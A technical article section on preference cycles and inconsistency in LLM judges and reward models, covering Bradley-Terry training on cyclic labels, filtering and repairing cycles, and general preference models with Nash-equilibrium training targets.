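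The scores from a single pass always give a ranking, but the verdicts from separate passes may not fit into one. If such a model gave a 5 to whichever response was listed first and a 4 to the second, then passes containing A then B, B then C, and C then A would produce a cycle, because the first response would win each time. Yang and colleagues shuffled the responses during training to prevent position bias, which makes such an extreme case unlikely but doesn't rule out smaller shifts in score.

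Scoring the responses together rather than separately raised average accuracy over six benchmarks. The average rose from 54.0 to 64.8 percent with Molmo2-4B as the base model, and from 63.0 to 65.1 percent with Qwen3-VL-4B.

Joint scoring helped most reliably on the two benchmarks that ask for the best of four responses, where it gained 7 to 11 points with both base models. The Qwen version did worse than separate scoring on three of the four pairwise benchmarks. Giving up fixed scores may therefore help a developer who needs to choose among several candidates in one pass, but there is less reason to do so for comparing pairs.

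### When a judge's scores and comparisons disagree

A developer could avoid cycles by asking a language-model judge for scores instead of comparisons, but the two formats often give different results.

*TrustJudge* tested this on 10,800 pairs of responses. The judge scored each response from 1 to 5 and also compared the two directly, in both orders, with a disagreement between the orders counting as a tie. The paper counts six of the nine possible combinations as conflicts:

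| | A wins the comparison | Tie | B wins the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has the higher score | Agreement | Conflict | Conflict |
| Equal scores | Conflict | Agreement | Conflict |
| B has the higher score | Conflict | Conflict | Agreement |

The share of pairs in conflict was 23.32 percent for Llama-3.1-70B, 27.95 percent for GPT-4o, 29.73 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 36.65 percent for Llama-3.2-3B. The paper introduces these conflicts as cases where a lower-scored response beats a higher-scored one, but only two of the six cells fit that description. The other four involve a tie in one format and a winner in the other, so the share of outright contradictions could be much smaller than 23 percent.

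A coarse scale makes such mismatches likely because it often gives two responses the same score, which is a mismatch unless the comparison is also a tie. If the two scores were independent and spread evenly over five levels, they would be equal in 20 percent of pairs. On a 100-point scale, they would be equal in 1 percent.

Rounding also discards information. Suppose the judge gives one response a 60 percent chance of scoring 4 and a 40 percent chance of scoring 5, and another a 60 percent chance of scoring 4 and a 40 percent chance of scoring 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.6.

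When *TrustJudge* used these averages on the same five-point scale, Llama-3.1-70B's conflict rate fell from 23.32 to 17.08 percent. The drop doesn't measure exactly how many conflicts came from equal scores, because some newly separated scores will put the two responses in the wrong order, and a pair that used to tie in both formats can now conflict. But a 17 percent conflict rate is still substantial, so equal scores can't be the whole explanation.

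The rate also depends on what the judge assesses. In a separate test on 120 questions, Llama-3.1-70B judged factuality, coherence and helpfulness one at a time, and its scores conflicted with its comparisons in 52.2 percent of pairs on average.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the only reasoning model in the paper, did poorly. Its conflict rate was 58.75 percent, about twice that of Llama-3.1-8B, and 44.6 percent of its subsets of four responses contained a transitivity violation, compared with 20.3 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics damaged its ability to judge. Results from a single small model can't show that reasoning itself caused the poor performance.

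*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* used the stricter test described earlier, in which the answer with the higher average score must also win the direct comparison. Gemini-2.5-Pro was consistent on 68.5 percent of pairs in the easy set and 32.5 percent in the hard set. The best judge, GPT-5-Chat, reached 77.7 and 41.5 percent.

Without ties, random guessing in both formats would give 50 percent agreement. All the judges were below that on the hard set, so ties probably account for many of the failures. One model wrote all six answers to each hard question, and a judge could easily give several of them the same score. Gemini-2.5-Pro's failures on 67.5 percent of hard pairs therefore shouldn't all be counted as contradictions.

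Agreement between a judge's scores and its comparisons is also a different property from transitivity. On the hard set, Llama-3.1-8B had the least consistent comparisons of the thirteen judges but the third-highest agreement, at 40.3 percent.

These results suggest that switching to scores would change many verdicts to remove a small number of cycles. Gupta and Kumar found cycles in only 0.8 to 3.3 percent of triples when Llama-3.1-70B compared summaries. At the conflict rate reported in *TrustJudge*, the switch would change the verdict for nearly a quarter of pairs, though many of these changes would only be from a win to a tie. The absence of cycles wouldn't show whether the new verdicts were better or worse.

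### Reasoning first, then scoring

Scalar scores don't have to come from a model that skips reasoning. Lee and colleagues' system, LatentRM, combines the two in one call:

1. A language model reads the prompt and all k responses. It writes a rubric, an assessment of each response and a provisional score from 0 to 10 for each.
2. A second model, which starts as a copy of the first, reads all of this text.
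3. The system takes the second model's internal state just before each provisional score and converts it into a number with a linear layer. These k numbers are the final scores.

Training uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best response from all k, then the best of the rest, and so on. If $s_i$ is the score of the response in place i, the probability of the ranking is

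$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{k} e^{s_j}}.$$

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top response comes first with probability 0.67, and the next one then comes second with probability 0.73, so the full ranking has probability 0.49.

The second model learns to make the ranking in the training data more probable. The first model is trained by reinforcement learning, with the logarithm of that probability as its reward, so it is rewarded for reasoning that helps the second model, even if its own provisional scores are wrong. Lee and colleagues found that the final scores often corrected such errors, so the final ranking can contradict the scores in the written analysis.

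Like any model that scores several responses together, this one can produce cycles across calls but not within a single call. Its reasoning covers all the responses in the prompt, and the instructions encourage it to compare them, so the same response may seem clear or muddled depending on the others. Even with the same responses, a second run can produce different reasoning and different scores.

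Combining the results of several calls can create a cycle, depending on how a developer does it. If three calls produce the rankings in Condorcet's example, a majority vote on each pair creates a cycle, while averaging each response's scores over the three calls gives a ranking, possibly with ties.

Lee and colleagues trained four reward models from the same base model on the same data and compared them. Kendall's tau, in the third column, measures agreement between two rankings and is 1 when they match. The last two columns give accuracy on benchmarks outside the training data. PPE Correctness consists of difficult prompts, many in mathematics, science and code.

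| Model | Final scores come from | Kendall's tau, test split of training data | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | One response, no reasoning | 0.673 | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Generative | Scores written after reasoning | 0.588 | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| Multitask | Linear layer after reasoning, separate training goals | 0.706 | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| LatentRM | Linear layer after reasoning, shared training goal | 0.712 | 82.8% | 72.1% |

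Adding a linear layer after the reasoning gave better results than either the scalar or the generative model. LatentRM's lead over the multitask model is too small to trust because Lee and colleagues trained each model only once.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the scalar model reads one response at a time while LatentRM reads all of them together. Yang and colleagues found that reading responses together improved results even without reasoning. Testing a scalar model that reads the whole list but writes no analysis would separate the two effects.

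The ordinary scalar model was better in some areas. It had the highest accuracy on PPE Correctness's instruction-following prompts, at 64.1 percent compared with LatentRM's 55.4, and the highest tau on the safety data, at 0.929 compared with 0.850. In *Think Twice* (2025), the scalar model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B had the highest RewardBench score, at 95.1, but the paper's own 8-billion-parameter reasoning reward model had a higher average over several benchmarks. Larger reasoning models generally did better than both scalar and ordinary generative ones, but the small reasoning judge JudgeLRM-7B had a lower average than even the weaker scalar models.

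A reward model with fixed scores can be accurate, but fixed scores don't guarantee that training on them will improve a model. Lee and colleagues used each reward model to train a copy of Qwen3-4B. The copy trained with LatentRM won 58.5 percent of comparisons against the copy trained with the scalar model, and 56.9 percent against the original Qwen3-4B. By this indirect measure, the copy trained on the scalar model's perfectly transitive rewards was no better than the original.

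### What a forced ranking hides

A scalar reward model almost always ranks one response above another, even when there is no good reason to. Scores of 2.013, 2.011 and 2.008 produce a strict ranking just as 9, 5 and 1 do. LatentRM's instructions even require a strict ranking, with small differences between near ties, such as 7.9 and 8.1.

Cycles in a pairwise judge's verdicts at least show that something is wrong. If a judge can't tell the responses apart and has to guess, the chance that its verdicts happen to form a ranking is

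$$\frac{n!}{2^{n(n-1)/2}}.$$

If a judge picks the winner of each pair at random, the chance that its verdicts form a consistent ranking is 75 percent for three responses, 12 percent for five and about 0.015 percent for eight. A developer who compares every pair among eight responses will almost certainly notice that the judge is guessing, but with only three responses the guesses will usually look like a real ranking.

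Scores can also reveal a close call, but only if someone checks the gap between them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges score responses and also compare them directly. The scores differed by an average of 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither judge's scores differed significantly between the two sets of responses. In direct comparisons, the same judges still picked winners, and their choices often changed on questions where the scores were nearly equal.

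In this case the scores were the better guide to uncertainty. A reward model trained with Bradley-Terry allows a similar check, because a score gap of 0.1 corresponds to a 52.5 percent chance that the higher-scored response wins. A developer who keeps only the order loses that information. But the percentage can be badly wrong on unfamiliar prompts, where a model may produce a large gap for superficial reasons.

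### Does transitivity track accuracy?

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* argues that a judge's inconsistency sets a minimum on its errors. TOV is the smallest number of verdicts that must be changed to make the whole set consistent. If the correct verdicts form a ranking, with ties allowed, then correcting every error would make the set consistent, so the judge must have made at least TOV errors.

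The argument is sound if a correct ranking exists. With 30 verdicts per question, it implies that on the hard set at least 13.6 percent of Gemini-2.5-Pro's verdicts, 22.3 percent of GPT-5-Chat's and 29.6 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's were wrong. However, it doesn't limit how many more could be wrong. A scalar reward model's TOV is always zero, so the minimum number of errors calculated this way is also zero, even if the model puts every pair in the wrong order.

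The paper reports that TOV correlates with error rates at 0.879 on RewardBench 2 and at 0.791 on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the wrong response is deliberately appealing. These correlations are weak evidence about cycles, because most of TOV comes from order dependence. Intra-Pair Instability, which measures only order dependence, correlates slightly more strongly with errors on both benchmarks.

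*Pair Difficulty Matters* is more sceptical, concluding that transitivity is a weak basis for choosing a judge. Brocai and Becker measured how well each judge's overall ranking matched human ratings, using six judges and two sets of texts. The rank correlation between transitivity violations and ranking accuracy was −0.608, which was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing five measures.

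That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. A correlation of −0.608 isn't small, and the corrected p-value of 0.174 implies an uncorrected one of about 0.04. Twelve data points are too few to distinguish a weak relationship from a moderately strong one. None of the judges produced any cycles, so the correlation concerns only tie violations.

Their theoretical argument is more convincing. Under Bradley-Terry, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood of the data by the gap between the two scores:

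$$\ln P(A \text{ beats } B) - \ln P(B \text{ beats } A) = s_A - s_B$$

A reversed verdict matters very little when two texts are nearly equal in quality, but it is strong evidence of an error when they are far apart. Brocai and Becker tested this with simulated judges that all agreed with humans on 60 percent of pairs. The judges that erred mostly on pairs far apart in quality produced much worse rankings.

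The real judges fit this pattern. Gemma-3-4B kept the same verdict in both orders on only 22 percent of pairs of school texts, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, but the two rankings matched human ratings about equally well (0.676 and 0.691). Across all judges, ranking accuracy correlated much more strongly with consistency on the most distant pairs (0.897) than with consistency on the closest pairs (0.245).

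This makes consistency on distant pairs a more useful test for pairwise judges than the overall rate of violations. The test cannot separate good scalar reward models from bad ones, because they are all consistent on every pair by design. Assessing their rankings requires comparing them with human rankings or known correct answers.

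## What does Bradley-Terry training learn from cyclic labels?

Bradley-Terry training gives the three responses in a balanced cycle the same score. If the labels cover one pair more often than the others, training turns the same cycle into a ranking, and the ranking depends on which pair that is. Collecting more labels removes cycles that arise by chance, but not those that a judge produces every time.

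### When scores can match the labels exactly

Suppose a judge labels many comparisons between responses to one prompt. Let $q_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that involve responses i and j, and let $p_{ij}$ be the share of those that i wins. Training looks for the scores that minimize

$$L = -\sum_{i<j} q_{ij}\left[p_{ij}\ln \sigma(s_i - s_j) + (1 - p_{ij})\ln \sigma(s_j - s_i)\right].$$

Here σ is the logistic function, so $\sigma(s_i - s_j)$ is the model's predicted chance that i beats j. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when this prediction equals $p_{ij}$. The score gap must then equal the log-odds of the labels:

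$$s_i - s_j = \ell_{ij}, \qquad \ell_{ij} = \ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}}.$$

Going around a cycle, the score gaps add up to zero, so an exact fit requires that the log-odds do too:

$$\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA} = 0.$$

This condition is also sufficient. We can give C a score of zero and use every other response's log-odds against C as its score. If the sums are zero around every cycle, then $s_A - s_B = \ell_{AC} + \ell_{CB} = \ell_{AB}$, and the same holds for any other pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves a general version in which some pairs can lack labels, as long as the comparisons connect all the responses.

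Transitive labels can fail this test too. In the earlier example, where A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 90 percent of the time, the sum is 2.2 + 2.2 − 2.2 = 2.2.

When an exact fit is impossible, training finds a compromise in which every response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number:

$$\sum_j q_{ij}\,\sigma(s_i - s_j) = \sum_j q_{ij}\,p_{ij}.$$

For a given set of comparisons, the scores therefore depend only on how often each response won, not on which opponents it beat. If every pair appears equally often, the response with the most wins gets the highest score.

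### A balanced cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80 percent of the time, and the three pairs appear equally often. The log-odds of each win are ln 4 = 1.386, so they sum to 4.159 around the cycle instead of zero.

Each response wins 80 percent of its comparisons with one opponent and 20 percent with the other. All three have the same number of wins, so the best fit gives them the same score and predicts 50 percent for every pair. Its loss is ln 2 = 0.693. A model with a separate probability for each pair could predict 80 percent and reach the minimum possible loss:

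$$-0.8 \ln 0.8 - 0.2 \ln 0.2 = 0.500$$

The scores are the same as for three equally good responses. A developer can tell the two cases apart only by collecting several labels per pair, because equally good responses would each win about 50 percent of the time instead of 80 or 20.

When the comparisons are balanced, the cycle distorts only the scores of A, B and C relative to each other. If a fourth response loses to each of A, B and C 80 percent of the time, its score is 1.386 below theirs, as it would be without the cycle.

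### Sampling one pair twice as often

Now suppose the labels are deterministic, so that A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A. With equal sampling, all three scores are again the same. But if the pair A, B appears twice as often as each of the other pairs, A wins two of every three comparisons, C wins one of every two, and B wins one of every three.

By symmetry, the best scores have the form a for A, 0 for C and −a for B. Matching A's predicted wins to its actual wins gives

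$$2\sigma(2a) + \sigma(a) = 2,$$

which has the solution a ≈ 0.42.

| Pair | Labels | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 100% | A wins 70% |
| B against C | B wins 100% | B wins 40% |
| C against A | C wins 100% | C wins 40% |

The model ranks A first, C second and B third, which contradicts two of the three verdicts and half of the labels. The ranking A, B, C would contradict only one verdict and a quarter of the labels. So Bradley-Terry training doesn't necessarily produce the ranking that contradicts the fewest labels.

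If the pair B, C appears twice as often instead, the order is B, A, C. If the pair C, A does, the order is C, B, A. The judge's preferences are the same in all three cases, and only the sampling differs.

Leaving a pair out has an even stronger effect. Without any comparison of C and A, the remaining labels fit the ranking A, B, C perfectly. Because the labels for each remaining pair are unanimous, training widens the score gaps until something else, such as a penalty on large scores, stops it. If the comparison of A and B is left out instead, the labels fit the ranking B, C, A just as well.

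A dataset with only two responses per prompt can't contain a cycle. The judge's inconsistency can then appear only across prompts, for example if the judge rewards brevity on one prompt and completeness on a similar one. A reward model that has to fit both labels with the same features will probably learn a compromise between them.

*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) describes this kind of misfit as "not benign" and most severe when the data are simple wins and losses. Complete and balanced comparisons can make the fitted scores easier to interpret, but they don't remove the misfit.

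### Noise and systematic cycles

Cycles that arise by chance become rarer with more labels per pair. For three responses with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the chance of a cycle falls from 12.7 percent with single verdicts to about 0.005 percent if the judge compares each pair 25 times and the majority decides.

Identifying the better of two responses takes many labels when the pair is close. One of Xing's results implies that if the better response wins 55 percent of the time, no method can keep its error rate at or below 5 percent with fewer than 81 independent labels.

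Random mistakes also shrink the reward gaps. Suppose the true scores are 2, 1 and 0, and 10 percent of labels flip at random. Even with unlimited data, the fitted gap between neighbours falls from 1 to about 0.74, though the order stays the same.

A systematic cycle, by contrast, persists as more labels are collected. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) proves a lower bound on the excess loss for cycles of any length in which each response always beats the next one. If no pair appears more than c times as often as any other, the excess loss per comparison is at least (ln 2)/c for every possible set of scores.

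With equal sampling, c is 1 and the limit is 0.693. Ten labels on each of three pairs then make a Bradley-Terry explanation very implausible, because even the best-fitting scores give those 30 labels a probability of one in a billion. In the example where one pair appears twice as often, c is 2, so the limit is 0.347, and the actual excess loss is 0.642.

### What a policy does with the scores

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of strength λ, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{s/\lambda}$, where $s$ is the response's score. It then rescales the results to add up to one, so only the differences between scores affect the policy.

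Equal scores leave the proportions of A, B and C unchanged, so a balanced cycle wastes the labels but doesn't push the policy in an arbitrary direction.

The small gaps between the scores in the unbalanced example exist only because of sampling, but they do push the policy toward A. If the three responses start with equal probabilities and λ is 0.1, scores of 0.42, 0 and −0.42 lead the policy to produce A 98.5 percent of the time. But the judge preferred C to A in every comparison, so a model that always answered C would beat the trained policy almost every time.

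Random label flips are much less harmful. Shrinking a gap from 1 to 0.74 has the same effect as raising λ from 0.1 to about 0.136, so the policy stays closer to its starting point but still favours the right response.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same problem, even though it trains the policy on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss also depends on a difference between two scores, which it computes from the policy's own probabilities, so the cycle condition still applies. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gives guarantees for preference learning when the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit, but notes that no scalar reward can fully capture cyclic preferences.

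### Uneven sensitivity can reverse a ranking

Xing studies why labels might fail the cycle condition when the evaluator has a consistent underlying view. The theory assumes that the log-odds have the form

$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}(R_i - R_j).$$

$R_i$ is the reward that the evaluator would give response i after careful consideration. The multiplier $\beta_{ij}$, which can't be negative, measures how much attention the evaluator pays to the difference. The default $\eta_{ij}$ covers influences such as presentation order. Whether scores can fit the labels depends on these two terms:

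- If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, Bradley-Terry training recovers the true rewards, apart from their scale.
- If each response also gets a fixed bonus, for example for being concise, the fit is still exact, but the scores include the bonus.
- If attention varies from pair to pair, the cycle sums are usually not zero, and no scores fit exactly.

The cycle test therefore doesn't detect a fixed bias towards concise answers. More labels of the same kind can't reveal it either, because many combinations of reward, attention and default produce the same win rates.

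Uneven attention can reverse a ranking without any preference cycle. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B and B is better than C. At one setting, the win rates are:

- A beats B 60 percent of the time.
- A beats C 60 percent of the time.
- B beats C 88 percent of the time.

A beats both B and C, so it is the Condorcet winner. But B's two win rates sum to 1.28 and A's to only 1.20, because B's advantage over C is so obvious. When all pairs are sampled equally, training gives B a score of about 1.11, A about 0.98 and C zero. The model therefore ranks B first, even though the majority favours the better response in every pair.

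Xing's theory is about human attention, but the arithmetic also applies to a language-model judge that detects some differences more reliably than others. For example, a judge might detect a broken answer almost every time but a subtle factual error only slightly more often than chance.

### Measuring the misfit

When all the win rates are close to 50 percent, Bradley-Terry training approximately splits the log-odds into score gaps and a cyclic remainder. Xing shows that the excess loss is then about one-eighth of the average square of the cyclic remainder.

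In a balanced cycle, scores explain nothing, so the cyclic part is the whole log-odds value. This makes the approximation easy to check.

| Win rate on each pair in the cycle | Actual excess loss | One-eighth rule |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 67% | 0.057 | 0.060 |
| 80% | 0.193 | 0.240 |
| 95% | 0.495 | 1.084 |

The rule works well for weak preferences but overstates the excess loss from strong ones. The excess loss of a balanced cycle cannot exceed 0.693.

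Xing also tested whether human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, fit a single score per model. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The cyclic part made up 4.2 percent of the squared log-odds. In data simulated from the best Bradley-Terry fit, sampling noise alone produced an average cyclic share of 2.5 percent, and shares as high as 4.2 percent were rare (p = 0.008).

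The result is evidence against a perfect Bradley-Terry fit, but the misfit is tiny. After a rough correction for noise, it is 0.0013 bits per comparison, about 1/200 of the 0.278 bits for the 80 percent cycle. No individual trio was statistically significant after correcting for the number of trios, and the evidence weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half wins.

These votes combine many people and prompts, which can create a cyclic part even if every voter is consistent. They also provide little evidence about a judge's labels on a single prompt. The test is stricter than a search for preference cycles among whole models. Xu and colleagues found no such cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts.

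### Do richer representations expose more cycles?

A scalar reward model scores each response from its embedding, a list of the response's features, so two responses with the same embedding must get the same score.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that this splits the excess loss into two parts:

- **Embedding loss** comes from differences between responses that the features don't capture.
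- **Agreement cost** comes from preferences that remain visible in the features but that no scalar reward can fit.

Their theory assumes that each annotator follows a Bradley-Terry model with personal scores, and that training uses the average win rates. The annotators may disagree in any way, so the averages can form cycles. The split uses only the win rates, so it also applies to a single judge with cyclic preferences.

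In their example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next two-thirds of the time. Each response has two features, with values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A model that uses only the first feature can't distinguish the first response from the third. A model that uses both can distinguish all three, but no scores fit the cycle.

The total excess loss is 0.057 for each pair of different responses in both cases. With one feature, the cyclic preferences average out to 50 percent between the groups, so all of the excess loss is embedding loss. With two features, the cycle becomes visible, and all of the excess loss is agreement cost.

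Dong and colleagues also give a lower limit for the agreement cost:

$$\text{agreement cost} \ge \frac{1}{18}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\kappa\, C^2\right]$$

C is the cycle sum for a random triple of responses, as represented by the features. The weight κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among the three pairs. The result assumes that the reward model's predictions are no more extreme than the win rates.

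For three responses in an 80 percent cycle, the lower bound is about a quarter of the actual excess loss. The bound is least informative for the strongest cycles. As the win rates approach 100 percent, κ shrinks faster than the squared cycle sum grows, so the bound approaches zero while the actual excess loss per pair approaches 0.693. Dong and colleagues say that the weight κ reduces the influence of cycles that contain a nearly even pair, but their formula gives the least weight to cycles that contain a nearly certain pair.

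They conclude that both very simple and very detailed representations can be suboptimal. In experiments with synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human preferences between chatbot responses, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as the representation became more detailed. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

Richer features can't raise the lowest possible loss if they keep all the old distinctions, because a model can ignore the new ones and reproduce the old scores. If the fit is best at an intermediate level of richness, the cause must be something else, such as incomplete training or limits on the scores. The theory supports only the conclusion that better features can't remove the part of the loss that comes from cycles.

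The paper also considers repeated rounds in which a policy shifts towards high-reward responses and the reward model trains on the new responses. Dong and colleagues show that this process can settle only when all the responses the policy still produces have the same reward. This follows from the update rule, which multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and would hold even without cycles. The rule has no penalty for moving away from a starting model, so the result doesn't directly apply to training methods with such a penalty.

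### Filtering out cyclic labels

Instead of changing the model, a developer can remove labels before training. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ELSPR*, do this for data used to train pairwise judges. Their method has three steps:

1. For each prompt, build a graph in which every response is a point and an arrow runs from the winner of each comparison to the loser.
2. Find the groups of responses that can all reach one another by following arrows. In the boiling-water example, A, B and C form such a group.
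3. Remove the labels that make the preferences non-transitive, and keep the transitive ones. Labels between different groups are always transitive, because an arrow back would merge the groups.

On AlpacaEval, non-transitivity was 13.8 percent lower in judges trained on the filtered data. Their structural entropy, a measure of how unclear their overall preferences were, fell by 0.088. Yu and colleagues also had people check the kept and discarded labels.

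| | Kept labels | Discarded labels |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between human annotators | 52.6% | 34.4% |
| Agreement between the model's label and humans | 80.6% | 51.2% |

The discarded labels were less reliable, and the low human agreement suggests that many of them involved close or subjective comparisons. But just over half matched the human judgment, so the filter also removed many usable labels.

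A filter like this can remove many correct labels, depending on how it treats labels inside a group. In the earlier example of eight perfectly ranked responses, reversing only the verdict between the first and the last puts all eight in one group. A filter that drops every label in that group would remove 27 correct labels along with the wrong one, while a more selective filter could remove just the wrong one.

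*Voting with the Graph* (2025) proposes a way to choose which verdicts to train on. A judge compares all the sampled responses to a question, and the system then looks for a large set of verdicts without cycles before training the policy. Finding the largest such set is computationally hard, so the method uses the number of cycles each verdict appears in as a guide. The paper argues that verdicts in more cycles are more likely to be wrong.

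In the eight-response example, counting the cycles that each verdict belongs to easily identifies the error, because the reversed verdict is in all six cycles and every other verdict is in at most one. If the error is instead that the third response beats the first, there is only one cycle, and counting can't show which of its three verdicts is wrong. Reversing the verdict between two neighbouring responses creates no cycle, so the method can't detect that error.

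Removing a single verdict can also make a reward model worse. In a balanced deterministic cycle, Bradley-Terry training gives A, B and C equal scores. If a filter deletes the verdict that C beats A, the remaining labels support a confident ranking of A over B over C. Deleting a different verdict would produce a different winner. Without evidence that the deleted verdict was wrong, it is safer to keep all three or drop all three.

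Methods for noisy labels have a similar problem. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) includes a method that trains several reward models on the data and treats the labels with the lowest reward gaps as mistakes. The gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. In the example with scores of 0.42, 0 and −0.42, the gap is 0.84 for A over B and −0.42 for each of the other two verdicts. If the method flipped both of those, every label would fit the ranking A, C, B, which arose only because one pair appeared twice as often as each of the others.

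Some methods, such as versions of DPO that are more robust to noise, change the loss instead of the data. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) contrasts these with its approach, which removes cycles from preference graphs before training. Correcting the loss for random flips can't remove a systematic cycle. If 10 percent of labels flip at random, an observed win rate of 80 percent implies a true rate of 87.5 percent, so the correction makes the cycle stronger.

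ELSPR's results are for pairwise judges, which can learn a cycle from their labels. A scalar reward model can't learn a cycle, so filtering should matter less for it when the comparisons are balanced. Filtering could matter more when they are unbalanced, because it removes verdicts that uneven sampling would otherwise turn into reward gaps.

### Repairing cycles on SummEval

The main evidence against repairing cycles is Gupta and Kumar's result on SummEval, where their repair never changed agreement with the human ranking by more than one swap between neighbours. The table gives the coherence scores as Kendall's tau, which is about 0 for unrelated rankings. It also includes the Schulze method, a voting rule based on chains of wins, which scored the same as repair for every judge.

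| Judge | Win rate and Bradley-Terry | Schulze and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.571 | 0.643 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.714 | 0.643 |

Bradley-Terry scores matched the human ranking exactly as well as win rates did, as one would expect when every pair appears equally often.

Gupta and Kumar attribute this result to the small number of cycles in the verdicts, which left little to repair. Repair didn't help Mistral-Small-3.1, whose ranking was almost unrelated to the human one, for another reason. Making verdicts consistent can't correct a judge that consistently prefers the wrong summaries.

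This doesn't contradict ELSPR's finding that labels in cycles are less reliable. If those labels mostly compare responses of similar quality, many of them can be wrong without much effect on the overall ranking. The two studies also tested different things. Gupta and Kumar repaired a ranking of whole systems without training a model, while Yu and colleagues filtered labels for individual prompts and trained new judges on the remaining labels. Neither study trained a scalar reward model, so neither shows whether removing cyclic labels would improve such a model's rewards.

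## Do preference models that can represent cycles do better?

Some do better than scalar reward models, but probably not because they can represent cycles. A general preference model can fit cycles that a scalar reward model cannot. However, its published gains come mostly from benchmarks without cycles, and its other tests used artificial cycles. When responses have a single true ranking, a scalar model can find it with fewer labels.

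### A vector for each response

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, built a general preference model that reads one response at a time, as a scalar reward model does, but outputs a vector instead of a single number. In two dimensions, if A has the vector $(a_1, a_2)$ and B has $(b_1, b_2)$, the preference for A over B is

$$s(A, B) = a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1.$$

The logistic function turns this into the chance that A beats B. The product is antisymmetric (swapping A and B only reverses its sign), so the model can't have position bias.

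The Bradley-Terry model is the special case where every response has a vector of the form (r, 1), which makes the product $r_A - r_B$, the difference between the two rewards.

Other vectors can form a cycle. Take three vectors of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.866)
- C = (−0.5, −0.866)

For A over B, the product is 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866, and by symmetry it is the same for B over C and for C over A, so each response beats the next 70 percent of the time. The model can multiply the product by a scale it sets for each prompt. A scale of 1.6 raises the win rates to 80 percent, which fits the balanced cycle for which Bradley-Terry training could only predict 50 percent.

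The model doesn't have to produce cycles. If all the vectors lie within a half circle, their preferences form a ranking.

Larger models use four, six or eight dimensions, split them into separate planes and add up the products from each plane. With enough dimensions, they can represent any set of pairwise preferences. They also take less compute to run than a pairwise judge, because they need one pass per response instead of one comparison per pair.

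### What to aim for when no response is best

In a cycle, a policy that always gives the same response is easy to beat, because another policy can always give the response that beats it. Munos and colleagues proposed a different target in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, credit with bringing this approach to language models. Training looks for the policy π with the best win rate against its toughest opponent π′:

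$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi').$$

No policy can guarantee a win rate above 50 percent, because an opponent can copy it. A policy that guarantees 50 percent is a Nash equilibrium. With a finite set of responses, such a policy always exists if it can choose among them at random.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80 percent of the time, and a policy gives these responses with probabilities a, b and c. Its win rates are:

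- against A: 0.5a + 0.2b + 0.8c = 0.5 + 0.3(c − b)
- against B: 0.8a + 0.5b + 0.2c = 0.5 + 0.3(a − c)
- against C: 0.2a + 0.8b + 0.5c = 0.5 + 0.3(b − a)

For all three to be at least 50 percent, c must be at least b, a at least c, and b at least a, so a, b and c must each be one-third. Opponents that mix responses do no better, since their results are averages of these three.

The shares change if the cycle is uneven. If A beats B 90 percent of the time, but B beats C and C beats A only 60 percent of the time, the equilibrium gives A and B one-sixth each and C two-thirds. A wins the most comparisons overall, but C beats A.

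These shares depend on the win rates, not on how many labels each pair has. In the earlier example where one pair appeared twice as often, Bradley-Terry training favoured A. A general preference model that learned the same win rates would lead to shares of one-third each.

The approach can also help when there is no cycle. If one response beats every other, the equilibrium always gives that response. In Xing's example of uneven attention, that response is A, which Bradley-Terry training ranked second.

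Later methods include Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), which samples several responses, estimates how often each one beats the current policy, and raises the probability of the winners. Zhang and colleagues' General Preference Optimization (GPO) does the same with log-odds instead of win rates, which changes the target slightly. In the uneven cycle, GPO's equilibrium chooses C 73 percent of the time, and a policy that always answers B would beat it 51.9 percent of the time. In Stackelberg learning from human feedback (2026), one policy responds first and another sees that response before giving its own.

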